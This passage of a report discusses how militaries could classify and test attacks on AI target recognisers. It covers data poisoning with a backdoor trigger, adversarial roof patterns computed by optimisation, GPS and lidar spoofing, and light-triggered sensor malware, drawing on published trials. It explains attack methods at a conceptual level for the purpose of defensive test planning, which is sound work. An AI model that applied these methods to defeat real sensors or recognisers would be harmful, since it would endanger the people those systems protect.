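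| Copied model | Partly: a crash site or a network | Yes: the wreck, or the ability to query the model | Yes: confidentiality | None at first | Access and property point to cyber; the mission is unharmed |

Poisoning is the easiest attack to call a cyberattack, but even it can have a physical step. In the orange mark example, someone corrupts the files, and months later someone else paints the mark on a truck in the field. A cyber team might find the tampered pictures and a range crew might notice the missed trucks, but each would need the other's findings to understand the whole attack.

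The copied model is a warning against relying on mission results alone, because a tester who watched only the mission would find nothing wrong.

For the painted roof and the false signal, the path test gives the same answer as the access test but a different answer from the property test. Path and access depend on what the attacker does, so they are more useful for deciding who could imitate the attack in a test, while the property test is more useful for deciding what the testers should measure.

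### How NIST and MITRE classify attacks on AI

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed official classification of attacks on AI. It sorts attacks on predictive AI, which includes image recognisers, by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers' goals are close to the property test. An attacker may want to break a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy, which here includes the confidentiality of the model itself. Evasion violates integrity. Poisoning violates integrity if it causes particular errors, or availability if it makes the model useless. Model extraction, or copying a model, compromises privacy.

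The list of attacker capabilities is more useful for planning a test. It includes control over the training data, the model, the source code, and the inputs the model receives in use, as well as the ability to send queries and see the answers. An enemy who paints a truck controls a small part of the aircraft's input. Planting the orange mark requires control of both the training data and the input, and Vassilev and colleagues describe such "backdoor" attacks as the only ones in the literature that need both.

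An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full knowledge of the system and its training data, to "black-box", meaning little or none. An enemy who has never seen the recogniser starts with a black-box attack. If the enemy then recovers the model from a crashed aircraft, they know its parameters but perhaps not its training pictures, so their next paint pattern is an attack between the two extremes. Testers who try only black-box patterns would therefore learn little about how the remaining aircraft will perform after one crashes behind enemy lines.

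The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues assigns attacks on the platform that runs the AI to traditional cybersecurity. It excludes ordinary inaccuracy too, so a recogniser that misses muddy trucks is faulty but not under attack. Spoofing the satellite receiver is also outside the field.

NIST's taxonomy thus separates adversarial machine learning from traditional cyberattack, although it uses computer security terms throughout. Some coverage drops this distinction, such as the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, which describes the whole subject as cyber attacks. A program manager who knew the taxonomy only from such coverage could easily conclude that NIST had classified all these attacks as cyberattacks.

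ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts an attacker's steps into tactics (the attacker's aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them), following the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. ATLAS includes the physical environment among the ways of gaining access to a model, so an enemy who puts an object where a camera will see it has gained access. By that standard, the truck's painter has access. The table gives the opposite answer because its criterion is whether the attacker entered something the defender controls.

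Neither classification assigns testing to anyone, since the NIST guidance is voluntary and ATLAS is a reference work. Treating evasion as a security problem means that testers have to imitate an opponent who studies the system and adapts, but they do not necessarily need a cyber red team's qualifications. To imitate the painted roof, a team needs a truck, someone who can compute patterns against a model, and someone who can paint. A planner can work out such a list from the capabilities in the NIST taxonomy, which is probably the taxonomy's main use in deciding who should test.

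### Is fooling a sensor hacking?

US law has a similar problem with definitions. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found it unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who fool an AI system without breaking into it.

The 1986 act prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging such a computer without authorisation. Courts have read "protected computer" broadly enough to include mobile phones, so the difficulty is in interpreting the other terms.

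In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless car company learns how to deface a stop sign so that a car's detector reads it as a speed limit sign, and does this near a competitor's plant. A car misses the stop sign and someone is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted "information" to the car. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court accepted a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch centre as a transmission. The act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by altering the car's software.

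The defence also has a good case. The founder bypassed no security measure, and Calo and colleagues consider it a stretch to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission of code or commands. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare a win. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold the gambler liable, who had not circumvented its security.

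The paper's harder problem is deciding what not to count as hacking. Wearing make-up that causes a shop's face recognition system to identify a shoplifter as someone else is technically very close to defacing the stop sign, so a court that calls the sign hacking will struggle to explain why the make-up is not. The act doesn't always require harm when the computer belongs to the government and serves security, so make-up at an airport might become a federal offence. Courts can't simply draw the line at physical danger either, because tricking a car doesn't always hurt anyone and fooling a camera sometimes does. The mission test fails for much the same reason. If the Pentagon counts a printed pattern on a roof as a cyberattack, it will need a reason to exclude an ordinary camouflage net that also defeats the recogniser.

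Other cases in the paper cast doubt on the access test. In one, a lender invites the public to rate pictures of risky behaviour, and teenagers poison its model by submitting thousands of skateboarding pictures rated "risk averse", using the website as intended. In another, an employee with permission to use a medical model sends it unusual queries and reconstructs private data used to build it. Neither attack involves a break-in, but both cause the sort of damage people associate with hacking.

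Calo and colleagues see dangers in both readings. A broad reading would give prosecutors too much room and discourage security research, since the act has no exception for researchers. A narrow one could leave companies with little reason to make their systems hard to fool. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfairness, without deciding whether tricking a system is hacking. The Pentagon can also avoid that question, since its AI manual already requires testers to include evasion in survivability testing without calling it a cyberattack.

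Later legal developments address part of the argument. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The ruling makes it harder to treat odd queries as hacking when the user has permission to query the model. The case was not about damage by transmission, so it leaves the stop sign example unresolved. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act. That policy reduces the risk to researchers but does not prevent private lawsuits.

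This law does not govern how the Pentagon tests its own aircraft, and an enemy army will ignore it. The hypothetical cases are still useful for testing any proposed definition, because they involve familiar technical methods but prompt very different intuitions about blame.

### Can anyone catalogue and patch a model's weakness?

Cybersecurity teams usually deal with specific flaws in specific products. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and identifies the affected product, usually by version. The maker can then release a patch, and users can check whether they have installed it. Specialists disagree about how well the weaknesses of AI models fit this system.

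The existing system for reporting software flaws is best suited to poisoned models and bugs in model-loading software. If a model is poisoned, engineers can identify the file, describe the trigger, such as an orange mark, and replace the file with a clean one. These cases support the argument for using the existing system, which already gives buyers a way to learn about flaws and puts pressure on makers to fix them.

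Evasion fits poorly, because the recogniser has no single faulty line of code to correct. Suppose the engineers retrain it on pictures of painted trucks, and its recall on them goes back up from 0.40 to 0.85. They have dealt with that pattern, but an enemy with a copy of the new model can look for another, and the retraining may have made the recogniser worse at something else. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist in cryptography, and theorists have begun to prove limits on common defences. Developers adopt many of these defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

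A weakness to evasion may also affect more than one product. Calo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers designed image noise against a publicly available model, then sent the altered pictures to a commercial service whose workings they did not know. The service labelled a dog as a "veil". If the same noise works on other models, a record that names only one maker and one version is incomplete. As of 2018, attacks that transferred between models generally needed heavier distortions, which people might notice. This matters less to the enemy in the convoy example, who has to fool only the recogniser if nobody looks at unmarked pictures.

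Some catalogues list types of weakness or attack without defining what counts as a cyberattack. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes to their inputs badly. NIST gives evasion the identifier NISTAML.022. These labels help testers compare results across programs, but they apply to almost any image recogniser, so a maintenance crew cannot use them to determine whether its aircraft has a problem that another aircraft lacks.

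A useful record of the painted roof would therefore look more like a range report than a software advisory. It would give the model version, the pattern, the height and lighting, the loss of recall, and how much the attackers knew about the model. Forms designed around a vulnerability identifier may have no place for most of this. The word "vulnerability" can also mislead, because live fire testers use it for what happens to a system after a hit.

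## Are camouflage patterns and decoys a matter for effectiveness testing?

Camouflage patterns and decoys are mostly a matter for effectiveness testing. A pattern painted on a truck's roof matters to a unit only if it makes the unit miss more trucks, which testers can measure by flying over painted and unpainted trucks and counting the misses. But a capable enemy will compute a pattern to fool the recogniser, using the recogniser itself or a similar model, so a test with ordinary camouflage can make the aircraft look much better than it is.

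### How an attacker computes a pattern

Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting the model until its error on labelled pictures is as small as they can make it. For evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to make the error as large as possible. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ), with δ in S

Here x is the picture, y is the right answer ("truck"), and f is the recogniser. L is the loss, a number that grows as the recogniser's answer gets further from the right one. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. The first attacks of this kind changed every pixel in a picture slightly. Someone painting a truck can change the colours completely, but only on the truck and only with paint that exists.

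An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how changing each pixel's colour would affect the loss, adjust all the pixels slightly to raise the loss, and repeat. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, repeated these steps 150,000 times for nearly every patch they made. An attacker without a copy can run the same calculation on another model and hope that the pattern also works against the target.

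A pattern on a real truck has to work in more than one picture. The aircraft passes at different heights and angles, the light changes, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker therefore maximises an average:

maximise the average, over t in T, of L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ), with δ in S

Each t is one view of the truck, such as from 40 metres up, slightly to one side, at midday. T is the whole range of views the attacker expects. A computer draws a new view from T at random for each step. Specialists call this method "expectation over transformation".

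The averaging makes the attack much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, computed roof decals for simulated vehicles and tested them on a model that labels every pixel of an aerial picture. When they fitted a decal to one picture and could use any colours, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels that the decal didn't cover. When one decal had to work on many vehicles and from many views, the loss was only 6.5%. With printable colours and a coarser design, these losses fell to 26% and 3%.

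Distance also limits how much detail an attacker can use. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals for a height at which each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. The camera blurs finer detail, so the pattern has to use fairly large blocks of colour.

### Physical trials

In 2022 the evidence suggested that patterns of this kind barely worked from the air. Hartnett and colleagues, mostly RAND Corporation researchers, filmed a Jeep from a drone on a desert property in California, usually from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested four versions of a well-known object detector. In digital tests, their larger patch cut the best version's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.02. A random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. They then printed patches up to four feet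 square and put them on the Jeep's roof and on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The team suspected that the patches failed mainly because of their scale. On screen, resizing one patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. At the scale of the satellite pictures used to compute it, that patch would have been 48 metres wide, but the printed version measured about 1.2 metres. Only one of the patches had been randomly resized during the computation, and that did not help it. The trial is therefore better evidence against patches made for the wrong scale than against painted roofs in general.

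The patch's success on screen would also have been of limited use for hiding a truck. With the best version, the detector's average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so it still found nearly as many vehicles as before. The patch mostly caused false detections, so it would have worked better as a decoy than as camouflage.

Later outdoor results favour the attacker more. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patches against YOLOv3, an older detector, with full access to the model. They minimised its highest "objectness" score, its confidence that something is there, and added penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. One design was a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, and another was three long strips on the ground around the car. The 7,351 frames of test footage were shot in sun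 and shade, from about 40 metres above a street and about 60 metres above a car park.

On screen, the ground strips cut the objectness score by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch did better. On the street, it cut the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one case and 25% in another. Woo and Lee's explanation is that the strips work only in the right position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Over the car park, the roof patch cut the score by 25% to 79%.

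These figures are confidence scores, and the detector misses a car only if its score falls below the detection threshold. The choice of measure can also change which patch looks stronger. When Woo and Lee added simulated weather to the computation, the roof patch lowered objectness less (by 54% instead of 73%) but lowered average precision more (from 56% without a patch to 4%, instead of 6%). The outdoor test compared the patched car with an uncovered one. On screen, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 29%, so part of the outdoor effect may come from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites an earlier publication, so the footage may be older than the paper.

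Shrestha and colleagues dealt with the last problem by comparing each computed decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Against four detectors, the computed decals appeared to succeed in 3% to 7% of cases, but between half and nine tenths of that success also occurred with the ordinary decals. The net effect never exceeded 2.6 percentage points.

The models that label every pixel were easier to fool, but success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. A decal succeeded against one of them in 69% of cases when the camera looked nearly straight down from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

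The same team printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights. This does not rule out the 12% success rate predicted by the simulation, because with no successes in 21 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13%. The decal worked only in one of three pairs that the team had excluded because the camera was too close.

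In some conditions, printed patterns can lower a detector's confidence when viewed from 40 metres. It is much less certain how many vehicles they would hide from a modern military recogniser at its working height, and published experiments on civilian cars and public models cannot settle this.

### Striped trucks, tyres and inflatable tanks

An enemy may not need to compute anything to hide objects from military AI, because older methods of hiding them often work better. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects from military AI were infeasible because they required too much knowledge of the target and impractical ways of reaching it.

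Photographs from June 2026 showed that Russian forces in Ukraine had painted bold white patterns over the usual dark green of some military trucks. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two designs, zebra stripes and leaflike swirls, that cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The paint is apparently meant to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. Russian vehicles tend to share camouflage schemes and markings, and a model may learn these as part of what a Russian truck looks like, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

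Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly, because Ukrainian engineers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the paint.

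These stripes count as evasion, but painting them requires neither a copy of the model nor a computer. They also make a truck more conspicuous to people. TWZ points out that such paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. It also notes that many AI-assisted drones still leave critical decisions to a human operator. The paint may therefore help most while a drone is searching by itself.

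An inflatable tank fools people as well as machines. Russian crews have also laid tyres on parked military aircraft, which TWZ describes as a way to confuse seekers that match a target against stored images. This trick depends on a machine making the comparison, since a person can still see that the object under the tyres is an aircraft. It doesn't obviously depend on machine learning, because a seeker can match images without a trained model.

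In the example aircraft, the soldier's check protects the unit against only some of these tricks. The soldier looks at a picture when the recogniser marks something. If a patterned board on the ground makes the recogniser report a tank, the soldier sees a board and moves on. An inflatable tank may fool both the recogniser and the soldier. If stripes stop the recogniser from marking a truck, the soldier may never look at the picture, even though the truck would be obvious to a person. A human check is therefore much better at catching false alarms than missed vehicles, and testers who measure only the recogniser will not see the difference.

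### Does a machine observer change the category?

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that physical objects can now be used for cyberattacks. For example, a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. The report classifies the attack by its effect on the machine, which is only one of the four possible tests for a cyberattack.

A rule based on the observer would have odd results. If the soldier turned off the recogniser and watched the video directly, the striped truck would stop being a cyber threat and become camouflage, although nothing about the truck or its crew had changed. The test organisation would need two teams to test the same paint, and the responsible team would depend on whether the recogniser was on.

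A machine observer does change how to run the test. Nobody can judge by eye whether a computed pattern will fool a recogniser, whereas an experienced officer can judge roughly how well a camouflage net hides a truck from other people. Soldiers also differ in what they notice, but every aircraft with the same version of the model has the same weakness. Testers therefore do not learn ten times as much by flying ten aircraft over one painted truck as by flying one, and in a war the whole fleet could miss the same convoy.

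The results also go out of date faster, because developers keep retraining the recogniser, whereas soldiers' eyesight hardly changes. These are good reasons to repeat the test often and bring in machine-learning specialists, but a painted pattern is still not a computer intrusion.

### A worked example

Suppose testers fly the aircraft over 20 plain trucks and 20 trucks with a computed pattern on their roofs. The recogniser finds 18 of the plain trucks and 8 of the patterned ones. The rates are 0.90 and 0.40, the same as in the earlier example, which used a set of pictures instead of flights.

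Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the pattern had no effect, the 26 detections would have been spread at random over the 40 trucks. The probability of a split at least as unlikely as the one the testers saw would then be about 0.002 (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

How much this matters depends on how many trucks carry the pattern. If the enemy paints a share q of them, the expected detection rate is

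0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.9 − 0.5q

Suppose the aircraft must find 80% of trucks. It meets the requirement if q is at most 0.2. If the enemy paints one truck in ten, the expected rate is 0.85 and the aircraft passes, but if they paint half, the expected rate falls to 0.65 and it fails.

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, Smith (2023) says that testing and evaluation compare a system with its requirements, while a cyber assessment looks for vulnerabilities even if the system meets every requirement. The cyber finding here would normally be that a pattern exists which hides trucks from the recogniser, regardless of how many trucks the enemy paints with it. The effectiveness finding would be that the aircraft meets its requirement only if no more than a fifth of the trucks carry the pattern.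 Because the effectiveness finding is a rate under a particular threat, someone has to specify that threat.

Both findings are useful. If intelligence analysts expect the enemy to paint 5% of trucks, the aircraft passes with an expected rate of 0.875, and a commander may reasonably use it. The engineers still need to know about the pattern, because the enemy could paint the other 95% in a week.

With software, one success is usually enough to prove that an exploit exists. A maintenance laptop does not load a hostile model by accident, so a red team that makes it do so once has shown the flaw. But the recogniser misses 2 plain trucks in 20 even when no one is attacking it, so one missed truck with a painted roof proves very little. Testers need a comparison group of plain trucks even to show that the pattern works, so the cyber finding depends on the same kind of counting as the effectiveness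 finding. Ordinary decals accounted for most of the apparent success against Shrestha and colleagues' detectors, so a test without a comparison group would have overstated the attack's effect.

Twenty trucks of each kind are enough to show that the pattern works, but not to measure its effect precisely. The 95% interval for the detection rate on patterned trucks runs from 0.19 to 0.64. If the rate on plain trucks is 0.9, the aircraft could start to fail the requirement when anywhere from 14% to 38% of trucks are patterned. The interval for plain trucks runs from 0.68 to 0.99, so the test has not established that the aircraft meets the requirement even when no trucks are patterned. To measure the patterned rate to within about 10 percentage points, the testers would need roughly 90 patterned trucks.

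The formula also gives every truck equal weight. An enemy with little paint would use it on rocket launchers before kitchen trucks. The aircraft could then find more than 80% of all vehicles and still miss most of the launchers, so the testers should report the detection rate for important targets separately.

### The case for effectiveness testing

How much harm a pattern does depends on conditions that only a field test brings together. Woo and Lee's best design on screen was not the best outdoors, and the success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' decal fell from 69% to 4% as height increased by a few tens of metres. A laboratory team could correctly show that a pattern fools the recogniser, while a unit flying at 100 metres might never have trouble with it. A pattern could also do more harm in the field than in the laboratory if dust and glare already leave the recogniser so close to its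 threshold that a crude pattern is enough to hide a truck.

According to RAND, combining data from different kinds of sensors and from images of different resolutions can reduce the risk from such attacks. Any such reduction counts in the system's favour in an effectiveness test, because the test covers the whole unit, including its other equipment.

Painted roofs are mainly a method for enemies who lack cyber access. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that attacking the AI by ordinary cyber means is often more practical than computing adversarial inputs for someone who already has that access. An enemy who can get into the aircraft's maintenance laptop, for example, would probably replace the model instead of painting roofs. Operational testers already have to represent enemies without cyber access when they put concealed vehicles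 on a range.

The best remedy may be to change how the unit operates rather than the software. The unit could fly lower, make a second pass from another angle, or have the soldier look at a sample of the pictures in which the recogniser marked nothing. Testers can try each of these during an effectiveness test and see how many more trucks the unit finds. A cyber report is more likely to end with a request to retrain the model. Retraining may work only until the enemy repaints, as Humphreys expects with the striped trucks.

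### The enemy who searches for the worst case

The main objection is that ordinary sampling can miss the patterns an enemy would use. Operational testers choose conditions that represent what a unit is likely to meet, then estimate how the system performs across them. This works for weather, which doesn't change in response to an aircraft's weaknesses, but an enemy who studies the aircraft will look for the condition in which it performs worst. In terms of the first formula, a random sample of patterns estimates the average loss, while the enemy is looking for the maximum.

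Tests on randomly chosen camouflage patterns can miss a weakness that an enemy could find. Suppose one pattern in a thousand hides trucks from the recogniser. If testers choose 20 patterns at random, the chance that they include at least one that hides trucks is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. They would almost certainly report that camouflage is no problem, but an enemy with a copy of the model might find such a pattern in an afternoon.

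*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows this with patterns that look much like ordinary military camouflage. Each pattern consists of angular patches of colour arranged around 256 points. The colours come from a fixed camouflage palette, and the computer can change only the positions of the points. The researchers put the patterns on the clothes of people in computer-generated scenes. A detector's average precision was 0.70 with random patterns in one dark palette and 0.26 with optimised patterns in the same colours. A test officer who had ordered uniforms in the random pattern would have had no reason to suspect the optimised one.

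An attacker may not need the same model the target uses. The researchers computed the patterns against a single detector, but the patterns also cut the average precision of a range of related detectors by a mean of about 0.37. Changing the colors removed most of the effect, so a test unit would have to match the colors as well as the shapes. The researchers ran the experiments on screen, with people instead of vehicles, and left physical trials for later.

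Cyber testers have an advantage here because they already assume an intelligent opponent who looks for the one weakness that matters. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends extending traditional cybersecurity testing to attacks on the AI component. It also describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Against paint, cyber defence helps mainly indirectly, by keeping the model secret so that the enemy has a harder time searching for a weakness, although the striped trucks required no secret information.

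Effectiveness testers can reply that they too can search for the worst case. Before the test flights, specialists could compute patterns under stated limits, for example with a copy of the model in one round and without it in another. They would try several candidates outdoors, because the best one on screen may fail there, and then choose one or two. The testers would paint these on trucks and count detections in new flights, alongside plain trucks and trucks with an ordinary pattern of the same size. New flights are needed because the pattern that did best among many candidates was probably helped by luck.

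Simulation can cover viewing angles that would take too long to test in flight. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested vehicle camouflage in a driving simulator at eight elevation angles and at every two degrees around the vehicle, 1,440 directions in all, before photographing printed versions on 1:24 scale cars. Range flights could then focus on the directions where the recogniser did worst in simulation.

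The armed forces are used to imitating an enemy's appearance. In December 2026 the US Air Force introduced a disruptive camouflage that mimics enemy forces and is meant to make fighter pilots think harder in training (Fletcher, 2026, *US Air Force debuts ‘Reaper’ camo to mimic enemy forces*). Painting a truck to challenge a recogniser would apply the same idea to a machine, but someone would have to compute the pattern.

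*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the search for attacks and the measurement of their effects in one assessment. An independent team that includes machine-learning specialists would examine cyber weaknesses around the model, the model's performance, and adversarial attacks on it, and then work out how each problem affects the application. Team members who find a pattern that fools the model could then give it directly to those who measure how often it works.

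A finding that no pattern is harmful is only as reliable as the search behind it. Shrestha and colleagues attacked one model with full access to it and at first got a net success rate of 0.2%, which could easily have been mistaken for immunity. The rate rose to 5.6% after they corrected a fault in their own optimisation. An effectiveness report that found no harmful pattern should therefore state how hard the specialists searched, including what access they had to the model, how many patterns they tried and how long they spent. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the recogniser was strong or the search was weak.

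## Are false sensor signals electronic warfare?

Many false sensor signals are electronic warfare, but the classification depends on what the signal does when it reaches the sensor. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites fools the receiver before any AI model is involved, and electronic warfare testers know how to measure that. A signal that carries a command to hidden software is a cyberattack, even if it arrives by radio or light. Signals computed to exploit a trained model are harder to classify. They fit the doctrinal definition of electromagnetic attack because they use electromagnetic energy against an enemy's equipment, but the Pentagon's instructions for spectrum tests include no method for producing them.

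### Signals that fool the receiver

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. For each satellite i, it measures an apparent distance

ρᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + c·b

Here p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for b and the three coordinates of p. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the delay changes the computed b but not the computed position. Unequal delays shift the computed position, and even short ones matter because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond.

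Real GPS signals are weak and have a predictable structure. According to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), an advanced spoofer transmits imitations that match the timing and frequency the receiver expects, then gradually overpowers the real signals. A simpler method is to rebroadcast real signals with a delay. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) explains that a sudden jump in position is easy to detect, so a sophisticated attacker first matches the real signals and then makes the position drift slowly. Cryptographic authentication is a defence, but few civilian users have access to it. A small military aircraft with a commercial receiver would have the same weakness.

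In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, in an accident attributed to GPS spoofing, and was stuck for more than five weeks. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) searched position reports from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025, for movements that no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots. It found 31 areas where many ships showed such movements, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Independent reports supported 13 of those 22. One of the 31 areas was the part of the Red Sea where the *MSC Antonia* grounded months later.

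A ship can also broadcast a false position on purpose, for instance to evade sanctions, while its receiver works correctly. On a map, this may look the same as GPS spoofing, but no one has attacked the ship. Raymaker and colleagues distinguished the two mainly by checking whether many unrelated ships showed false positions at once. A tester who sees a wrong position likewise has to find out where the error entered the system before labelling it.

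Radar deception also depends on timing. A radar sends out a pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. A jammer can record the pulse and send back copies with different delays, and each copy can appear as a separate target. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, write the resulting signal as

x[n] = Σᵢ Aᵢ · s[n − τᵢ] · e^(jφᵢ)

where s is the radar's own pulse and Aᵢ, τᵢ and φᵢ are the strength, delay and phase of each copy. To pick out weak echoes, the radar compares everything it receives with the pulse it sent. The copies match the pulse as well as a real echo does, so they produce strong false peaks. A radar pulse travels out and back, so each microsecond of extra delay puts a false target 150 metres further away.

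Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has the same weakness. An attacker can capture a pulse and fire a delayed copy back at the sensor, which then records a point where there is no object. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a trial with a real laser spoofer and a lidar on a robot-like test rig. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three algorithms that estimate the sensor's position. These algorithms fit successive scans together geometrically, so the attacker did not have to exploit a trained model.

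Electronic warfare testing suits all these attacks. For hostile spectrum conditions, DoD's survivability manual tells planners to describe the enemy's capabilities and the physical paths an attack could take. They must then plan how to measure the loss of performance, the operators' reactions and the recovery. In the small uncrewed aircraft example, testers would transmit false satellite signals, compare the reported position with the true one, and see whether the soldier notices that the truck's coordinates belong to a farmhouse. The recogniser's recall would stay at 0.90, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

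### Signals shaped for a model

A false signal that gets past the receiver may still fail to fool the model behind it. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu Apollo, a driverless car system, detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres ahead. They first reproduced an existing laser attack on a real lidar and tried various shapes and angles. The lidar recorded the false points, but Apollo's trained detector never reported an obstacle. One likely reason was that their equipment could place points only within a horizontal angle of about 8 degrees, too narrow to form an obstacle so close to the car.

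The team then used full access to the detector to compute which false points would fool it. Ordinary optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time, rising to around 75% when they also sampled many starting arrangements of the points, because the optimiser often got stuck on a poor one. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a junction. The team modelled the inputs for these tests on measurements of the real sensor and did not fire lasers at a moving car.

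An electronic warfare crew that stopped after the first experiment would have reported that laser spoofing did not affect the car's driving. A cyber team might also have missed the weakness, because the attacker never enters the car's computer. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks unrelated to MITRE's knowledge base of the same name, such attacks are difficult to detect with standard cybersecurity defences because they manipulate the physical sensing process. The Pentagon's rule on evasion still requires testers to look for the weakness, but the instructions for spectrum tests do not mention trained models.

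With better equipment, an attacker may not need to exploit the model. Spoofers can now inject thousands of false points into each lidar frame, enough to form the shape of an object, without access to the model's parameters. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) inserted false cars and pedestrians into recorded driving scenes, and the perception system accepted 342 of 400, or 85.5%. A detector that reports a car when its data contain the full shape of a car is working as designed, so such a phantom is more like the inflatable tank than the painted roof.

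Testers could tell the two kinds of attack apart by showing the same false data to a person. If the person also sees a car, the signal has deceived the sensor, and ordinary electronic warfare methods can measure the effect. If the person sees a meaningless scatter of points, the attack probably depends on the model. Testing the data on a second model is less reliable, because a signal computed against one model often works against others too.

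The effect of a false sensor signal on the mission depends on the rest of the system. According to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), researchers generally consider hiding a real object more dangerous than adding a false one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how a hidden object leads to a missed detection, a planning error and then a collision. Among other conditions, this chain requires the vehicle to give lidar more weight than the other sensors when it combines their data. Testers therefore need the whole vehicle to find out whether fooling the lidar affects the mission.

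### Signals that carry commands

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, used light to activate malware that they had already placed inside a lidar. The light carried only a short key, which the malware read using the sensor's ordinary signal processing. The malware then added false points to the sensor's output or deleted real ones. The trigger worked from 300 feet (about 90 metres) away and, in other runs, on a vehicle driving past at up to 35 miles per hour.

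They also tested the attack on a tactical autonomous vehicle running unmodified production software. From about 100 feet away, they could make the vehicle stop, abandon its mission or hit an obstacle that the malware had deleted from the data. The vehicle's cameras still worked but did not prevent the collision. However, the researchers developed the malware in a closed test environment with the vendor's technical support, so the experiment shows little about how easily an enemy could get the malware into a real supply chain.

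This is a cyberattack through the spectrum because the damage comes from hostile code in the sensor's software. The light would do nothing to a sensor without that code. In its table of attack surface elements, DoD tells planners to evaluate susceptibility to this kind of attack, which it calls "cyberspace attacks in and through the EMS" (the electromagnetic spectrum). Under the manual, cyber test plans should also cover whether the spectrum helps or hinders an attack.

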